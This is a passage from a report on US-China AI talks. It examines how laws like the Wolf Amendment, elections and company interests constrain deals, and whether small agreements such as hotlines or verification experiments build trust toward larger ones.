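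### Laws, elections and companies

Even if two leaders want to keep a dispute in one area from affecting another, or to trade concessions between areas, domestic politics may stop them. The Wolf Amendment is the best example in science. Since 2011 Congress has used spending laws to bar NASA from working bilaterally with China or Chinese-owned companies unless a later law allows it. Projects with many countries are easier to arrange. NASA can also get an exception for bilateral work if it certifies to Congress, after consulting the FBI, that the activity won't transfer sensitive technology or involve officials with a direct role in human rights abuses.

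The amendment also covers the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which helps write American AI policy. In 2011 congressional auditors found that the office had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on meetings with Chinese officials. The Justice Department argued that Congress could not restrict the president's diplomacy in this way. The amendment does not cover the Treasury, which leads the current AI talks.

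Such laws can outlast their original purpose. The Jackson-Vanik restrictions applied to Russia until 2012, two decades after the Soviet Union collapsed and Russia stopped blocking emigration. Congress could also write chip controls into law, which would make it harder for a president to offer to relax them. Republican losses in the November 2026 midterms make Trump's control over such promises less certain. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see shifting politics in Washington as a threat to the détente with China.

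Supporters of talks have to defend them at home. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former officials argue that the dialogue gives Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This argument may persuade members of Congress, but it also gives Beijing a reason to say less in the talks.

Companies have conflicting interests in technology trade between the US and China. Before the Shenzhen summit, The Business Times' *AI chips, rare earths and trade* (2026) predicted that American technology executives would press for more lenient treatment of their businesses in China. Nvidia gains from chip sales, while Anthropic supports chip export controls and Huawei benefits from them. A deal that suits both governments may therefore have well-funded opponents in both countries.

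### Whether small agreements lead to larger ones

Diplomats often recommend starting with easy subjects. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that early results on farm trade could build more mutual trust. In *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), Kelly, Mishra and Murphy similarly call for making talks a habit before an emergency arises.

Some small steps came before larger ones. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline in June 1963 and on a partial ban on nuclear tests that August. But the Cuban missile crisis had made both governments more willing to negotiate, so the hotline may have had little to do with the treaty. The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 is better evidence that small steps can lead to larger ones, because it tested methods that the two sides needed for their 1990 rules on nuclear tests.

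Other agreements didn't lead to wider cooperation. The 1972 naval agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union made incidents at sea less common but didn't bring limits on either navy. In 2015 the United States and China made a promise on commercial hacking that broke down within a few years. Their officials also met regularly about safety at sea for two decades without making their crisis lines reliable.

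A government reveals little about its trustworthiness by keeping a promise it had no reason to break. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd argues that a gesture builds trust when it requires a sacrifice that an untrustworthy state wouldn't make. In December 1988, for example, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut his armed forces by half a million soldiers without asking for anything in return.

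By this standard, the incident channel and the Shenzhen understanding have built little trust so far. They could still help if officials use them to agree on definitions and get to know each other. Practical results can also survive a long break in relations. American shuttles began docking with Russia's Mir space station in 1995, using a system descended from the one on Apollo-Soyuz twenty years earlier.
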